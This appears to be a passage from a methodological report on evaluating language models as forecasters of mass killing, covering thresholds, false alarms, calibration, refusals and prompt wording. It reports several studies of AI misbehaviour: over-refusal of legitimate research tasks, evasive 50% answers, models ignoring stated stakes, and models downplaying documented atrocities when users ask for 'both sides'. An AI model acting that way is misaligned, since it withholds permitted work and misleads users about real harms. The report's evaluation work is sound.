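An official who is told that a country's risk of mass killing is 7.5% may still conclude only that it probably won't happen, and miss that very few countries have a higher risk. An evaluator can therefore give officials an alarm along with the probability and the threshold that triggered the alarm.

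A simpler approach might be to tell the model how harmful each kind of error is and let it decide. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their decisions when told the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could answer an exam or mathematics question or abstain. It gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost the stated penalty for a wrong one and scored 0 for abstaining. The penalty varied between versions of the prompt, up to 100 points, and in some versions the model also stated its confidence.

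If the penalty is λ and the chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, so the model should answer only when:

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This has the same form as the cost rule for alarms. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should answer if it is at least 9% sure. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100, it is 99%.

The models went on answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. With penalties of 10 or more, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average confidence of 67% on a set of very hard exam questions, far too low to justify answering most of them. Only 26% of its decisions matched what its confidence implied. An explicit instruction to use the confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

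Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold directly to the models' stated confidence. On the same hard questions, the average score, rescaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All ten models improved, but they all still scored below 0, which a model would have scored by never answering. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from answering fewer questions. The models' confidence was too high for the threshold to work properly, with a calibration error of 0.58 for GPT-5-mini.

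An evaluator who tells a model that a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm therefore can't assume that it will answer yes once the risk reaches 4%. Asking for the probability and applying the threshold separately is safer, provided that the evaluator has checked the model's calibration on low risks. The evidence for this is indirect, because abstaining on an exam question differs from answering no about persecution, and a model might give more weight to a missed genocide than to lost points. The confidence a model writes may also differ from whatever drives its decision, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

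### A fair comparison of the two questions

A comparison should change only the form of the answer. An evaluator could run it in four steps:

1. Use the same accounts for both questions, and name the same event and deadline in both. Asking about "genocide" in one and 1,000 deaths in the other would mix a difference in subject with a difference in format.
2. Ask the two questions in separate conversations.
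3. On a different set of accounts, measure the hit rate of the yes or no answers and find the highest threshold at which the probabilities have the same hit rate.
4. Apply this threshold, unchanged, to the probabilities for the test accounts, and compare the two sets of alarms on each control.

Matching the hit rates matters because almost any method can reduce false alarms by raising fewer alarms. Goldsmith and Butcher compared the Atrocity Forecasting Project's genocide forecasts with those of Barbara Harff and Ted Robert Gurr, and in two of the years compared, the hits were equal. In 2011, each list contained two countries that received UN warnings, but Harff and Gurr's had 18 false alarms and the project's had 13. In 2015, each had three hits, with 17 false alarms for Harff and Gurr and 12 for the project. These results favour the project, but the difference between the two sets of forecasts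 was not statistically significant over the whole comparison.

Choosing the threshold on accounts outside the test set prevents another unfair advantage for the probabilities. An evaluator who tries every threshold on the test accounts can pick the one that best fits the known outcomes, but can't adjust the yes or no answers in the same way. The threshold of 0.58 that worked perfectly in the eight-scenario example might give two misses and a false alarm on eight new accounts.

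Suppose the evaluator tests a model on 40 escalating scenarios and 40 controls. The yes or no answers catch 36 escalating scenarios, and the probabilities catch 35 with a threshold fixed beforehand. The hit rates are close enough to compare the alarms on the controls:

| | Probability raises an alarm | Probability raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is yes | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Answer is no | 1 | 27 | 28 |
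| Total | 3 | 37 | 40 |

The false-alarm rate is 30% for the yes or no question and 7.5% for the probabilities. With only 40 controls, neither figure is precise. The 95% interval for three alarms in 40 runs from about 3% to 20%, and the interval for twelve in 40 runs from about 18% to 45%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small numbers than the usual margin of error. For three in 40, the usual method would put the lower limit below zero.)

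Both questions used the same controls, so comparing the two answers to each control removes the variation between easy and hard accounts. This comparison can detect a difference even when the two intervals overlap slightly, as they do here. The two formats agree on 29 controls, which therefore don't help show which format is more prone to false alarms. Of the other 11, the yes or no question alone raised an alarm on ten and the probability alone on one. If the formats were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time. The estimated false-alarm rate is 22.5 percentage points higher for the yes or no question, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 37.

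The test would show that the probabilities raised fewer false alarms at that threshold, but not how many fewer. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 7.5% to within 3 percentage points would require about 300 controls. Several versions of the same account don't count as separate controls, for the same reason that repeated calls don't.

To test why the formats differ in false alarms, the evaluator can ask the yes or no question 20 times about each account and score the account by its share of yes answers. Varying the number of yeses required for an alarm, such as 15 or 19, gives a full ROC curve to compare with the curve for the probabilities. If the two curves are about the same, the model distinguishes the accounts equally well in both formats, and the single yes or no answers produced more false alarms only because the model needed less evidence to say yes.

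### How the choice of controls affects the rate

Two evaluators can get very different false-alarm rates from the same model and the same threshold if they choose different controls. Suppose a model raises false alarms on 40% of accounts with a registry and hostile broadcasts, and on 5% of accounts with milder discrimination. A set with 30 controls of the first kind and 10 of the second would have an expected rate of 31%. With 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second, the expected rate would be 14%.

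This also limits comparisons with real early-warning systems. The Early Warning Project has a false-alarm rate of less than one in five, but most of the quiet countries in its test show few signs of danger, so they are easier to classify than a set made up entirely of persecution cases. A language model with a false-alarm rate of 30% on matched controls could still be the better forecaster.

A study of hate speech shows that the mix of controls can create most of an apparent difference in false-alarm rates. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four Chinese models to classify 3,728 short texts about seven groups, some hateful and some harmless, from an existing test set. On the harmless texts, GLM-5.3-Flash had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% for those about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. This made the model seem much more likely to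 label a statement as hateful if it was about Black people.

Much of the original gap came from the choice of texts, because the test set did not contain the same kinds of text for every group. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people came from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves, and the set included these for only some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the model's false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher than the average for the other groups, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

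The same method confirmed that two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Differences in the rest of the text can't explain this gap. An evaluator who suspects that a language model is quicker to predict mass killing in Africa than in Europe could test this in the same way, by giving the model the same account for both and changing only the places and names.

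Wang and Song also found 26 texts that all four models misclassified, when independent errors would have produced about three. In 24 of them, the text was abusive but not aimed at a protected group, so it did not meet the test set's definition of hate speech, and the models apparently used a broader one. In a test on persecution, a control in which armed groups killed 600 civilians could cause the same disagreement. Answering yes would be wrong under the 1,000-death definition, but few people would call the warning a mistake. Reporting such controls separately would show how many false alarms depend on the evaluator's definition.

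Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily remove false alarms on difficult controls. The four models also reported their confidence in each classification. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.90. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the AUROC was only 0.78, and 84% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. It also misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Accounts of persecution that quote hostile broadcasts to condemn them might cause similar false alarms. If the model gives these accounts probabilities as high as those it gives the escalating scenarios, no threshold will separate the two.

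## Hedged answers and refusals

Many replies to a question about genocide don't give a clear yes or no, or a usable number. How an evaluator records these replies can change the false-alarm rate considerably.

### Sorting the replies

The table shows six invented replies to the registry account from the first section.

| Reply | Kind | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The registry and the broadcasts are warning signs of genocide." | Verbal hedge | Record a hedge and ask for a number in a new conversation |
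| "Between 10% and 40%." | Range | Check whether the threshold lies inside the range |
| "50%." | Possible hedge | Test whether the number moves with the evidence |
| "Yes, if the army starts to arm militias." | Conditional answer | Ask how likely the condition is |
| "I can't speculate about genocide." | Refusal | Count it separately |
| A reply that breaks off before the answer | Unreadable output | Repeat the call, then count it separately |

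The first reply, that the account shows warning signs but it is too early to say, is the easiest to misread. Every control has warning signs, because the evaluator chose the controls for having them. Suppose a model answers yes to 4 of 40 controls, no to 20, and gives this reply to the other 16. A coder will report a false-alarm rate of 50% if they take "warning signs" to mean yes, or 10% if they take "too early to say" to mean no.

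The evaluator can avoid this choice by allowing only yes or no, but then the record no longer shows which accounts were doubtful. If all 16 doubtful accounts get a yes, the false-alarm rate is again 50%, and nobody can see that most of the alarms came from those accounts. Asking for a probability in a separate conversation may recover some of that information.

An evaluator who allows free replies should fix the coding rules in advance and not tell the coders which accounts are controls. A coder who knows that mass killing followed may be quicker to read "deeply worrying" as an alarm.

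Condemning an atrocity is different from predicting one. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what older chatbots wrote about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Bing Chat added moralising statements to more than 60% of its answers about atrocities against Ukrainians when prompted in Ukrainian, but to none when given the same prompts in English. If a chatbot responded to accounts of persecution in the same way, someone coding the answers who counted moral condemnation as a yes would record more alarms in one language than in the other.

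Ranges and conditional answers are easier to handle. An answer of "between 10% and 40%" counts as an alarm at a threshold of 4% but not at 50%, whichever point in the range the evaluator picks. At a threshold of 20%, the answer could fall on either side, and using the midpoint of 25% would count an alarm that the model didn't clearly give. To get an overall risk from a conditional answer, the evaluator needs the risk if the condition holds, the risk if it doesn't, and the probability of the condition. If the model gives a 60% risk when the army arms militias, a 5% risk when it doesn't, and a 20% chance that it will, the overall risk is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%.

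### Words for probability

People disagree about what words such as "possible" and "likely" mean, which makes it hard for an evaluator to convert them to numbers. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most research finds that individuals use these words fairly consistently but differ from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

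Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66% to 100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale, but 60% to 90% on NATO's. Readers also took the IPCC's high- and low-probability terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the scale assigns them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that showing readers the scale made their interpretations only slightly more consistent with it.

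What people mean by "likely" also depends on the event. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. The lowest estimate was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high. Someone who calls mass killing "likely" could also mean a small probability that they regard as high for such an event.

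Phrases for low probabilities cover risks that an early-warning system has to tell apart. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of presenting the US intelligence community's scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The Early Warning Project's estimate for India, 7.5%, falls in that range but was the fourth-highest in the world. A coder who treats "very unlikely" as no alarm would miss that risk.

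Language models use words like "unlikely" roughly as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions. The models' averages ranked the expressions in the same order as people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading, because some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50.

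Models also gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable". Someone told by a model that mass killing is "unlikely" may therefore assume a lower risk than the model would give as a number. It is unclear whether the gap is larger for negative words than for positive ones, because the difference averaged about 2 percentage points and was only marginally significant.

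Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word and then, in a separate query, asked it to convert the word back to a number. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned a number within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. For those models, converting words to numbers would mostly add noise.

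Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried such a conversion on answers to quiz and mathematics questions. They compiled the average number that people attach to each of 115 expressions and used it to turn the hedges in two models' answers into confidence scores. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems, the scores did worse than chance.

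Duan and colleagues then fitted a number to each expression for each model, based on how often answers containing that expression were right. This improved the results but requires many answers with known outcomes. An evaluator of persecution accounts doesn't have those, so asking the model for a number is simpler.

### When 50% means no answer

An answer of 50% can be a real estimate. If half the accounts in a test escalate and the prompt says so, 50% is the right answer for an account that gives no useful evidence. But 50% can also be a hedge instead of an estimate.

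The evaluator can test whether an answer of 50% is a hedge by changing the evidence. One variant of the registry account could add confirmed reports that police have killed 300 people on the list, and another could leave out the registry and the broadcasts. If the added reports are four times as common before mass killing as in other cases of persecution, a belief of 50% should rise to 80%. A model that answers 50% to the original and both variants is either avoiding the question or ignoring the evidence, and its answer is uninformative either way.

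*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which answers of 50% can look evasive. Someone draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports its colour, and the model states how reliable the report is. An answer of 50% means that the report gives no information. The prompts described the reporter in different ways, such as "a Black male professor". With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Luna answered exactly 50% in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter as Black, and in 9% when it described the reporter as white.

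In every model and setting, at most 1.4% of answers fell between 50% and 60%, not counting those of exactly 50%. If the answers had simply reflected varying degrees of doubt, more of them should have fallen in that range. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat an answer of exactly 50% as a separate decision not to assess the reporter.

Some of these answers may still have been genuine estimates. The models had no information about the reporter's record, and several gave this as the reason for rating a true report and a false one equally likely. But they had just as little information about the white reporters, so this can't explain the gap between 46% and 9%.

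Another part of the experiment comes close to the test of changing the evidence. GPT-5.6-Luna, with low reasoning effort, assessed the same reporter for twelve rounds. It started at about 50% but changed its estimate when it received evidence. When the prompt said its estimates would be scored but never revealed whether a report was true, it stayed at 50% throughout. When it was told the truth after each round, its average estimate rose from 51% to 76%, close to the true rate of 80%.

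The model answered 50% more often when it was warned that the reports were not always accurate. The share of sessions with this answer rose from 34% to 72% when reporters were described as Black, and from 13% to 37% when they were described as white. A similar warning in a prompt about genocide might produce more evasive answers instead of better estimates.

A second test is to ask the model separately for the probability of fewer than 1,000 deaths, of 1,000 to 10,000, and of more than 10,000. If it answers 50% each time, the total is 150%, so the answers can't all be its beliefs. Asking only for the probabilities that mass killing will and will not happen would not reveal the problem, because two answers of 50% add up to 100%.

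Even capable forecasters fail such checks, so one inconsistent set of answers doesn't prove evasion. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, using news searches, often made forecasts that contradicted one another. They trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts for related questions together, after reading them and the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the smaller model didn't see the reasoning. The reasoning evidently contained information missing from the numbers, so an evaluator who gets an answer of 50% should keep the text that came with it.

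The effect of evasive 50% answers on the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. Every such answer on a control case counts as a false alarm at a threshold of 4%, but none do at 60%.

### Forecasts pulled towards the middle

A model can also hedge by moving every forecast towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* describes this as a general bias of language models, which may answer 60% when 85% would be right. The paper suggests that the bias comes from training on human feedback. Changing the prompt did little to reduce it. Stretching the forecasts away from 50% with a fixed slope of √3 improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on 498 questions. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%.

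The evidence that this weakness is specific to language models is less convincing. The stretched forecasts were averages of ten runs, and averaging can produce moderate numbers when the runs disagree. The median forecasts of human superforecasters also scored best after stretching, with a slope of 1.72 compared with 2.27 for the AI system.

One of the paper's examples of hedging is also doubtful. OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise within a month, after noting that the index had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but that doesn't mean 60% was too cautious.

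Later results are mixed. The same stretching slightly worsened the forecasts of Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 system. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a correction fitted to past outcomes improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and raised the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% from 79.9% to 82.7%. Stretching alone can't raise that share, because it never moves a forecast across 50%. The correction must therefore also have shifted the forecasts up or down, so the improvement doesn't show that they had been too close to 50%.

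Hedging towards 50% raises the forecast for a rare event. If a model needed the √3 correction, it would state about 10% when the evidence justified 2%, which would trigger a false alarm at a threshold of 4%. The correction would fix that forecast, but it would not change a 50% that the model gave to avoid answering.

### Adding a "benign" or "unclear" option

Some false alarms arise because none of the answer options fits. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, had four models classify 80 neutral Chinese texts written in an ironic style common on social media. When the labels were toxicity, group discrimination and suspected misinformation, the false-positive rate was 83.6%. Adding the label "benign" reduced it to 60.2%.

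The models still flagged most of the neutral texts. Some of these errors may be defensible, because human raters agreed with the study's reference labels only 53% of the time on other texts in this style.

A yes or no question about genocide already has a benign answer, "no". But if a prompt asks which stage of genocide an account describes, or which minority will be the victim of the next mass killing, every direct answer is an alarm. Adding "none" as an option lets the model answer correctly when the case is a control.

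An "unclear" option works differently, because it is never the right answer about what happened. Suppose a model raises false alarms on 12 of 40 controls when it has to answer yes or no. With "unclear" available, it answers yes to 6, no to 24 and "unclear" to 10. The false-alarm rate appears to fall from 30% to 15%, but six doubtful yeses may just have become "unclear". If the hits fall in the same way, the model hasn't become better at telling the two groups apart. The option can still help an analyst decide which accounts to read, if the evaluator reports the "unclear" answers separately.

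### What models refuse to answer

No published study appears to report how often language models refuse to assess the risk of genocide. The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), which asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often because of the survivors' graphic descriptions, even though the prompts explained that the work was for research. Detailed accounts of persecution could cause similar refusals. If the escalating scenarios are more graphic than the controls, models may refuse the escalating ones more often.

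Missing answers can also cluster on one conflict, which a low overall error rate can hide. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) sent 37,500 queries to a range of models and recorded only 95 errors (0.25%) after retrying failed queries up to five times. But 67 of the 95 came from two Mistral models on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

Refusals also depend on whom a prompt mentions and what language it is in. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among religious groups, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures. Claude and GPT models refused more often when the prompts were in Chinese, while Russian models refused most often when asked about Russian-born figures.

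Even a harmless task can trigger a refusal. In the game with coloured chips, a safety filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 54% of sessions before it could answer. The rate was 66% for reporters described as Black and 41% for those described as white. Every account of persecution names or describes a minority, so a model may answer about some minorities much more often than about others. Invented names might reduce refusals, but the test would then understate how often the model refuses to assess real cases.

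Searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to find refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a search for a stock phrase will miss many refusals. A search for "I can't" would also catch "I can't rule out genocide", which is a hedge. Some refusals are partial. A model may decline to use the word "genocide" but still put the chance of 1,000 deaths at 20%, and the evaluator can use that number.

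### Counting refusals

Suppose a model gets 40 controls, of which 6 raise an alarm, 24 do not and 10 meet with a refusal. It also gets 40 escalating scenarios, with 28 alarms, 4 answers of no and 8 refusals. The evaluator can treat the refusals in three ways:

| Refusals | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 of 30, or 20% | 28 of 32, or 87.5% | 1.99 |
| Counted as no alarm | 6 of 40, or 15% | 28 of 40, or 70% | 1.56 |
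| Counted as alarms | 16 of 40, or 40% | 36 of 40, or 90% | 1.53 |

The model's false-alarm rate on this set would be 15% if it had raised no alarms on the ten refused controls and 40% if it had raised an alarm on every one. The gap between these limits always equals the refusal rate, here 25%. Leaving out the refusals gives a rate of 20%, which is correct only if the model would have raised alarms on the refused controls as often as on the others. It also makes the model look best at telling the two groups apart (d′ = 1.99), because it treats the refused accounts as if they were as easy as the rest.

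Evaluators should report all three false-alarm rates, and separate refusal rates for controls and escalating scenarios. The most important false-alarm rate depends on what happens to refused accounts. A refusal takes about as much attention as an alarm if an analyst reads each refused account, but it has the same effect as a no if the software skips them.

Scoring probabilities also requires a rule for refusals. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used four-option questions and scored every refusal or unreadable reply as a random guess with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse most often on difficult questions.

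Most of the refusals in that test were responses to questions about a particular word in a well-known text, and most of those refusals cited copyright. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models produced most of the refusals overall, while Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models almost never refused and instead gave answers with low confidence.

When a model refuses to give a forecast, the equivalent of guessing is to forecast the base rate of the test set. Suppose half of the 40 accounts in a test set escalate, and a model answers 30 accounts with an average Brier score of 0.10 and refuses the other ten. Scoring each refusal as a forecast of 50% raises the average to (30 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.25) / 40 = 0.1375. The evaluator shouldn't use these substitute forecasts to count alarms, because they are all the same, so either all or none of them would become alarms depending on the threshold.

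Refusals can also make it unclear which question gives the lower false-alarm rate. Suppose the results for the 40 controls above came from the yes or no question, and that asking for a probability about the same controls gives 5 alarms, 33 forecasts below the threshold and 2 refusals. The limits on the false-alarm rate are then 15% to 40% for the yes or no question and 12.5% to 17.5% for the probabilities. These overlap, so the probabilities may not have the lower rate, even though the rates without the refusals are 20% and 13%. Asking again in new conversations may turn some refusals into answers and narrow the limits, but the comparison is fair only if both questions get the same number of attempts.

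## How prompt wording changes alarms and probabilities

Two evaluators who give a model the same accounts and ask for the same kind of answer can still get different false-alarm rates if they word the question differently. Only some changes in wording should change the answer, so an evaluator has to work out beforehand how a rational forecaster would respond to each one.

### What should change the answer

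Suppose the registry account from the first section is a control, and an evaluator changes one element of the prompt at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the probability | Effect on the yes or no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word "genocide" for the same defined event | None | None |
| Ask whether mass killing will not happen | 100% minus the first answer | Yes and no change places |
| Give the model the role of a human-rights monitor instead of a neutral forecaster | None | Only if the role changes the cost of an error |
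| State how bad a miss and a false alarm are | None | Can change |
| State a base rate | Moves, unless the model already assumed that rate | Can change |
| Ask for reasons before the number instead of after it | None | None |

Calling the event "genocide" should not change the probability if the prompt defines it as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 members of the minority. If the word has its legal meaning, genocide should normally be less probable than mass killing. If a model gives 40% for genocide and 25% for mass killing, the word "genocide" has probably raised its estimate.

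Stakes affect the threshold for an alarm, not the probability. A 10% risk justifies an alarm if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only 4 times as bad. However, a prompt that describes the stakes can accidentally give evidence about the risk. If it mentions that an embassy is deciding whether to evacuate, a sensible forecaster may infer that somebody already has reason to worry. Stating only in numbers how bad each error is avoids this.

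A human-rights monitor may reasonably raise an alarm at a lower risk than a neutral forecaster would, but the risk is the same whoever assesses it. The role can also imply which population an account comes from, since monitors mostly see accounts that already worry someone. The prompt should therefore state the population, whichever role it assigns.

A base rate should change both the probability and the alarm. Suppose the details of the account are three times as common in persecution that leads to mass killing as in persecution that doesn't. If 5% of persecution cases escalate to mass killing, the probability is about 14%. If 20% do, it is about 43%. With a threshold of 20%, the alarm changes from no to yes.

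A language model's probability can depend on whether it gives its reasons before or after the number. The model writes from beginning to end, so its reasons can influence the number only if it writes them first, and otherwise can only justify it. The order wouldn't matter to a forecaster who had already weighed all the evidence.

Models may not follow these rules. In the exam test described earlier, they hardly changed their decisions when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. In the biology test, stating the true base rate made their rankings worse.

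### The complement check

An evaluator can ask for the probability of mass killing in one conversation and for the probability of no mass killing in another. The two should add up to 100%. Suppose the model answers 30% and 55%, a total of 85%. If it understates whatever the question proposes by the same amount each time, its underlying estimate t and the error b follow from the two answers:

t + b = 30%

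(100% − t) + b = 55%

This gives an error of −7.5 percentage points and an estimate of 37.5%. Averaging the first answer with 100% minus the second gives the same estimate. With a threshold of 35%, the first answer would not raise an alarm, but the corrected estimate would.

The second question has to be the exact opposite of the first. "Will peace continue?" is not the opposite of "Will mass killing happen?" because armed groups might kill 300 people, which is neither peace nor mass killing under the 1,000-death definition. The probabilities of peace and mass killing should therefore add up to less than 100%.

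Yes or no answers need more care to interpret, because a forecaster who puts the risk of mass killing at 30% can reasonably answer yes both to "Is this a warning sign?" and to "Will mass killing probably be avoided?" The answers conflict only if the prompt sets the same threshold for both questions, for example by asking whether the risk is above or below 20%.

The wording can affect both answers even when they add up to 100%. If the word "killing" raises a model's estimate of the risk by 20 points in both versions, a model that would otherwise estimate the risk at 30% will answer 50% to each question and pass the check.

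### Evidence as fact and as hearsay

Accounts of persecution often rely on reports from people such as refugees, officials or neighbours. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang tested whether models treat information differently when it comes as a report. A model first read a caption of an everyday photograph and gave the probability that a further statement about the scene was true. In separate conversations, it then got the same caption with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

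Jhang ran the test on 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and software, using 120 or 240 captions for each. The main measure was how far the extra sentences moved the probability in the expected direction:

movement = (probability after a strengthening sentence − probability after a weakening one) / 2

If a model gives 80% after the first and 30% after the second, the movement is 25 points. When the prompt stated the sentences as facts, the average movement was 16 to 29 points. When the prompt attributed them to "someone", the movement was smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points (11% to 37%). The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and Qwen3.5-4B, where the movement was slightly larger with the attribution. The table shows six configurations.

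| Model | Movement, "learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Moves in the wrong direction, "learned" | Moves in the wrong direction, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
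| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

The models' probabilities also moved in the wrong direction more often when the prompt used "someone said" instead of "learned". Lower trust in reports can't alone explain this, because it should have made the probabilities move less but in the same direction. For a caption describing two college football players in a game, Google's Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for a statement about the scene from 80% to 0% when it "learned" that the players were all 10 years old. When "someone said" they were, it raised the probability to 100%, apparently because it dismissed the claim as incompatible with college football. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the speaker has doubts, or may lead a model to focus on the conversation instead of the claim.

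The effect is also small compared with the chance variation in some models' answers. When Jhang repeated the same prompt, Qwen3 8B's answers differed by almost 10 points on average, and GPT-6.1 sol's by about 2. A test on persecution would need many accounts to detect an effect of this size.

### Rumours and witness reports

The captions came with labels for whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, but not by how much, so the results can't show whether the models discounted reports by the right amount. For persecution, that amount depends on the source.

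Suppose that armies secretly deliver weapons to militias in 40% of escalating cases and 10% of controls, and that the risk before any news of a delivery is 20%. A reliable witness reports 95% of real deliveries and invents one in 1% of the other cases. A rumour circulates in 80% of cases with a delivery and in 20% of those without one. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of mass killing |
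|---|---|---|
| Confirmed delivery | 4.0 | 50% |
| Reliable witness | 3.7 | 48% |
| Rumour | 1.7 | 30% |

The witness's report should move the probability almost as far as confirmation would, and the rumour only a third as far, but "someone said" could describe either. A model that discounted every report by 20% would react too little to the witness and too much to the rumour, and might raise false alarms on controls full of rumours. The account should therefore include who made each claim and how they knew.

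The two groups of accounts also need similar sources. After a genocide, courts and historians often confirm what refugees first reported, but nobody may check the same claims in a country where no killing followed. If the escalating accounts say "the army armed the militias" and the controls say "refugees said that the army armed the militias", a model can tell the groups apart by their wording. The evaluator can prevent this by describing every event as observers knew it at the time.

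The effect of presenting a sentence as a report may also depend on whether the sentence is strengthening or weakening. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, GPT-6.1 sol's answers moved 90% as far on average when a strengthening sentence was presented as a report, but only 67% as far when a weakening one was. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar difference, while OLMo 2 showed the opposite. Jhang noticed this only after seeing the results and did not test it statistically.

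If the pattern for GPT-6.1 sol held for persecution, an alarming rumour would change the implied risk more when the question was about mass killing than when it was about its absence. Suppose the risk is 30% and a claim would raise it to 50% if stated as fact. Stated as a rumour, the same claim would raise the answer to 48% if the evaluator asked for the probability of mass killing. If the evaluator asked for the probability of no mass killing, the answer would fall from 70% to about 57%, which implies a risk of 43%. The complement check would detect the mismatch, since the two answers add up to about 105% instead of 100%.

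### Five estimates and reasoning first

Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number. This reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 configurations. The share fell from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 sol and from 42% to 5% for OLMo 2.

Fewer extreme answers would not necessarily improve forecasts of mass killing, since most countries have a two-year risk below 5%.

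Some models' probabilities also moved less in response to evidence. The shift fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points for OLMo 2 and by only 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 sol, with no measurable drop for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average, which moved more than the plain average. Evaluators who ask for five estimates should therefore keep all of them and their weights, because the plain average may barely move in response to a warning sign that changes the highest-weighted estimate.

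The spread of the five estimates may also reflect whether the prompt presents a claim as a fact or as a report. GPT-6.1 sol's spread narrowed by 18% after a sentence stated as fact, and was 9% wider when the same sentence was presented as a report than when it was stated as fact. A forecaster who is less sure about hearsay would show this pattern, but Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 did not show it.

In a smaller experiment on two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, Jhang asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the number. Both models became better at telling strengthening sentences from weakening ones, with AUROC rising from 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.86 to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini. The gap between facts and reports also narrowed for GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment used only 30 captions, so it is weak evidence for asking for reasons first, and Jhang did not test a prompt that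 asked for them afterwards.

### When a request for balance hides an atrocity

Some wording can make a model less likely to recognize mass violence. Kryshtal compared 15 basic scenarios with variations in which the user pressed for balance, claimed a profession or used coded insults. Each conversation had three turns. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. The table shows the effect of requests such as "give me both sides" in conversations about documented atrocities.

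| Configuration | Failures, basic scenarios | Failures, request for balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 87% |
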